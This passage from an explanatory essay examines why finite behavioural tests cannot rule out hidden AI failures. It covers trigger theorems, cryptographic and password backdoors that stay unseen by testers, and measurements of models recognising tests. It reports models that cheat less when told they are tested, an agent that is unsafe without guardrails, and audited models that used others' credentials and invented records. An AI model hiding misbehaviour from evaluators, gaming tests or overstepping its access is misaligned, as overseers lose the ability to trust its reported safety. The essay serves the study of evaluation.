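A short argument doubles the bound that Srivastava states. The probability that no test contains the trigger is (1 − ε)^m. In that case, the two models produce identical records, so the tester gives the same estimate for both. Their true failure rates differ by at least δL, so her errors for the two add up to at least δL. Her average error for one of the models is therefore at least (δL/2) × (1 − ε)^m.

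Suppose the car always fails in snow and never otherwise, and that it meets snow on one test drive in 10,000 but on half of its owner's drives. After 1,000 test drives, Srivastava's bound is 11 percentage points and the stronger bound is 23. A tester who has seen no snow and can't tell whether the car never fails or fails on half of its owner's drives can do little better than guess a failure rate of 25 per cent.

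Srivastava's proof is correct. As he acknowledges, it uses Lucien Le Cam's two-point method, a standard way to prove that statisticians cannot estimate something accurately. Its two models correspond to the boxes g and f in the proof by Maguire and colleagues, with probabilities added. His figure of 2,996 tests for a 95 per cent chance of meeting a trigger that occurs once in 1,000 tests is another instance of the 3/n rule.

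The theorem also depends on the tester sampling only from the test distribution, with no access to cases from real use. It requires that the two models behave identically whenever the trigger is absent, and that the tester have no other reason to rule out the unsafe one. Srivastava says that his models are worst cases and that the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

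His bound for a tester who chooses each case in the light of earlier replies is much weaker:

> (εL/4) × (1 − mε)

With ε at one in 10,000, this is at most 0.0025 percentage points. The proof places the trigger at random among all inputs, so on average the trigger is as rare in use as in the tests. A tester who always reported a failure rate of zero would be nearly right on average.

Srivastava uses cryptography to make the trigger common in use but practically impossible to find by testing. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves when they fit together according to a secret one-way function. Whoever controls the real inputs has a key for producing pairs that fit, but the tester has no feasible way to find such a pair. This assumes that suitable one-way functions exist. A much simpler construction, a version of Moore's combination lock, has the same effect without that assumption.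 The model could misbehave whenever an input contains a long secret password. If every real input contains the password, the model always misbehaves in use, but the tester would have to guess the password to trigger the misbehaviour.

### Can tests single out one disposition?

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that finite behavioural tests cannot determine which of several possible dispositions a model has. He calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any information correlated with being in a test, such as a standard opening instruction. The term does not imply that the model is conscious of anything.

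His theorem has three assumptions:

1. The tester observes only a finite set of interactions.
2. Some of the possible models respond to signs of a test.
3. Two of the possible models behave identically in every interaction the tester can observe, but differently elsewhere.

It concludes that the tester can't tell those two models apart. This is true, but it follows immediately from the third assumption, and the proof never uses the second. The theorem would also hold for two decimal boxes that did not detect the test and differed only on an untried number. It restates the argument about the altered box. For machines with states, Moore proved the more informative result that a different machine with the same test results always exists.

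If a system responds to the test itself, more tests of the same kind may not expose its faults. A box that errs only on 12 will fail as soon as the tester tries 12. But a model that behaves well whenever it receives the standard opening instruction will pass every test that begins with that instruction, whatever questions follow.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid with lava tiles. Guardrails always mark the safe route in the tests, but appear only half the time in use. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails.

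| Failures in 100,000 runs | In the tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Agent that responds to guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being tested, and "comply" when told that it was in use. After about 1,500 examples, it chose correctly every time on new questions. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model if someone wants one, but not that it tends to do so when no one intends it.

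The trained behaviour also usually failed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The model gave the intended answer in only 459 of 2,880 cases. It gave neither answer in two thirds of the cases, and all but one of the answers it did give were "refuse". The model had apparently learned to respond to particular words rather than to the idea of a test. A tester could have exposed the model by using the instructions for normal use in one of her tests.

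His other formal result is more useful, because it limits how much behaviour can differ between test and use:

> difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information about the setting)

The left side is the largest difference between the probability of any kind of response in a test and its probability outside one. The information, measured with natural logarithms, is how much the inputs reveal on average about whether the model is in a test. If they reveal nothing, the model must behave the same way in both settings.

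We can get a limit at least as tight without information theory. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 per cent of cases in use and 5 per cent of tests. An observer who sees one case, equally likely to come from either setting, could guess "use" if the model misbehaves and "test" if it doesn't. She would be right half of 30 per cent plus half of 95 per cent of the time, or 62.5 per cent. The model's behaviour can't reveal more about the setting than its inputs do. So if the best possible guesser, looking only at the inputs, is right with probability q, then

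> difference in behaviour ≤ 2q − 1

If nobody could tell tested cases from untested ones by their inputs with more than 60 per cent accuracy, the rates of misbehaviour in the two groups could differ by at most 20 percentage points. A model may behave identically in both groups even when they are easy to tell apart.

### How often language models recognise a test

Researchers measure recognition mainly by reading what a model writes while it works on a task, or by looking for signs of recognition in its internal calculations.

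Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen used the first method in a study that OpenAI published on 3 November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared six models' written reasoning in a test of whether a model respects warnings with their reasoning in roughly comparable real cases from anonymised records of a programming tool. Remarks about being in a test appeared in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, but also in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Even if the lowest test figure and the highest real figure belonged to the same model, a guesser who relied on these remarks would be correct about two thirds of the time. By the limit above, the models had enough information for their behaviour to differ by at least 33 percentage points.

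*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses the second method. For each of six models, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a property from a model's internal numbers. Given one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, the best probe for each model identified the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal numbers therefore contain information about whether a prompt comes from a test. This does not show that the models use that information, because a probe may pick up differences in style that have no effect on the model's answers.

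The AI developer Anthropic tries to measure both whether a model recognises that it is being tested and whether this affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator with access to the model's internal calculations reviews records of its behaviour in tests, and a judge scores each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means signs of recognition appear connected to something the model chose to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43 per cent of records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither how much the model's behaviour changed nor whether it became better or worse. Without this information, readers can't correct the other test results for the effect of recognition.

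### Whether their behaviour changes

The simplest experiment adds a sentence about testing to an otherwise unchanged task. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a programming task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task. The line may also have hinted at how to behave, and a model that recognised a test unaided would not receive that hint. The 34 per cent figure also came from a test, so the rate in real use could differ from both figures.

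Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues tested ten models with a similar design, as Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*. They gave each model everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. The dilemmas covered 32 values. Models followed the rule more often when the instructions said that someone might monitor their answers. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points. A model's size did not predict the difference. About a quarter of the variation came from how particular models responded to particular values. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

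In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of the attempts in which they correctly inferred the purpose of the test, but in only 22.8 per cent of those in which they took it to be a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick. A tester who assumed that models always behave better under test would have corrected the result in the wrong direction. But the real cases only roughly matched the test cases, so some of the difference may be due to harder tasks in the test. The warnings may also have been more confusing in the attempts where the models mistook the test's purpose.

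A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites findings by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are in a test has little effect on what models do, and by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The test results of a model that mentions the test in 80 per cent of cases may therefore represent its behaviour in use better than those of a model that mentions it in 10 per cent. Experiments by Peralice and by Ray and colleagues show that a statement about testing or monitoring can change some models' behaviour considerably, but neither shows how much ordinary test results misstate behaviour in use.

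### Testing under conditions of use

The obvious remedy is to make the tests more like real use, for example by driving the car in snow. In Srivastava's bound, this brings ε closer to δ. OpenAI said in July 2026 that a test is most useful when its tasks match the real ones in kind and length. After a model misbehaved in internal trials, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use.

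Realistic tests also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. But OpenAI has warned, Infobae reports, that a setting one generation of models treats as real may look artificial to the next. Even when a simulation is built from real conversations, a model can recognise it as a test if the simulated replies from other programs are inconsistent.

Under the limit of 2q − 1, tests must be almost indistinguishable from real use to give a strong guarantee. If the best possible guesser is right 55 per cent of the time, the failure rate in use could still be 10 percentage points higher than in the tests. To guarantee a difference of at most one in 1,000, the tester would have to ensure that no guesser could be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. With millions of guesses, she could show that one particular guesser does no better than that, but she couldn't show that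 no better guesser exists. Some situations are also hard to stage convincingly, since a tester can't, for example, give a model real control of a power station to see what it does.

She can instead vary the possible signs of a test, as peralice did, and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) recommend studying AI agents by systematically changing their surroundings, as researchers do with animals. If the tester had removed the guardrails from a few grids, she would have discovered the dangerous agent almost at once, but she has to think of the right thing to vary.

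Adversarial audits, in which testers or other AI systems search for failures, have the same limitation. *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists them as one of OpenAI's three methods, along with fixed tests and monitoring during training and use. According to Infobae, the audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish tasks and models that invented records without telling the user. Auditors can find a trigger that random sampling would almost certainly miss. If they find nothing, however, the 3/n rule does not apply, because they did not draw their cases at random.

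### Observation after release

Once people are using a system, its owner can sample from the real cases it handles. In the 3w/n formula, w is then 1, at least for the period sampled. Checking 3,000 randomly chosen cases without finding a failure would put the failure rate for that period below 0.1 per cent, whether or not anyone had foreseen what triggers a failure. A system's ability to distinguish tests from use matters little if the owner checks real use, as long as nothing in a case reveals whether it will be checked.

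However, any failure has already happened by then, which may be acceptable for a wrong price but not for an explosion. The owner also has to recognise failures, and the conversation may look normal even when a model has invented a record. The results apply only to past use, so if the shop starts selling more expensive goods or the program's date arrives, the old sample no longer represents what the system has to do.

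An owner can reduce the harm by releasing a system gradually, starting with tasks where mistakes do little damage. But the system's behaviour may depend on how much is at stake, as with an employee who never steals coins but would steal a large banknote, and then the early cases will not represent the later ones.

### Evidence from inside the system

Two systems that behave identically in every test may still work differently inside. An engineer who opened the box that errs on 12 would find an extra line of code, and one who inspected Volkswagen's software could find the part that recognised the test. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends adding records of a model's internal calculations to the evidence, though he does not claim that current methods can guarantee anything.

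Researchers can also change a model's internal calculations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal numbers so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that changing the calculations changes the behaviour. It can also let a tester observe behaviour that the model would otherwise show only to real users. But Hua and colleagues had trained the difference into the model themselves, so they could check whether the adjustment worked. With an unfamiliar model, a tester who sees no change can't be sure whether the model behaves consistently or the adjustment failed.

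Srivastava gives a theorem for how many cases a tester needs if she has a probe that detects the trigger with known accuracy. But the formula his proof uses to correct the probe's mistakes is wrong. Suppose the trigger occurs in 10 per cent of real cases, the model fails in exactly those cases, and the probe is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not the trigger is present. The true failure rate is 10 per cent, but his formula gives about 1.2 per cent even with unlimited data. The theorem also assumes that the tester has a random sample of real cases. If she can tell which of those are failures, she can count the failures directly, and about 740 cases are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

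A probe would be more useful for cases whose outcomes nobody can check, but its accuracy there is hard to establish. Researchers measure that accuracy on examples where they already know the answer, often made by training a trigger into a model. A trigger that arose another way might look different inside the model, so the tester again has to assume that the examples she checked represent the ones she did not. For the decimal box, reading the whole program avoids this problem, provided the machine runs the program as written. But a large language model has billions of internal numbers instead of ten readable lines, and researchers can so far interpret only some of what those numbers do.
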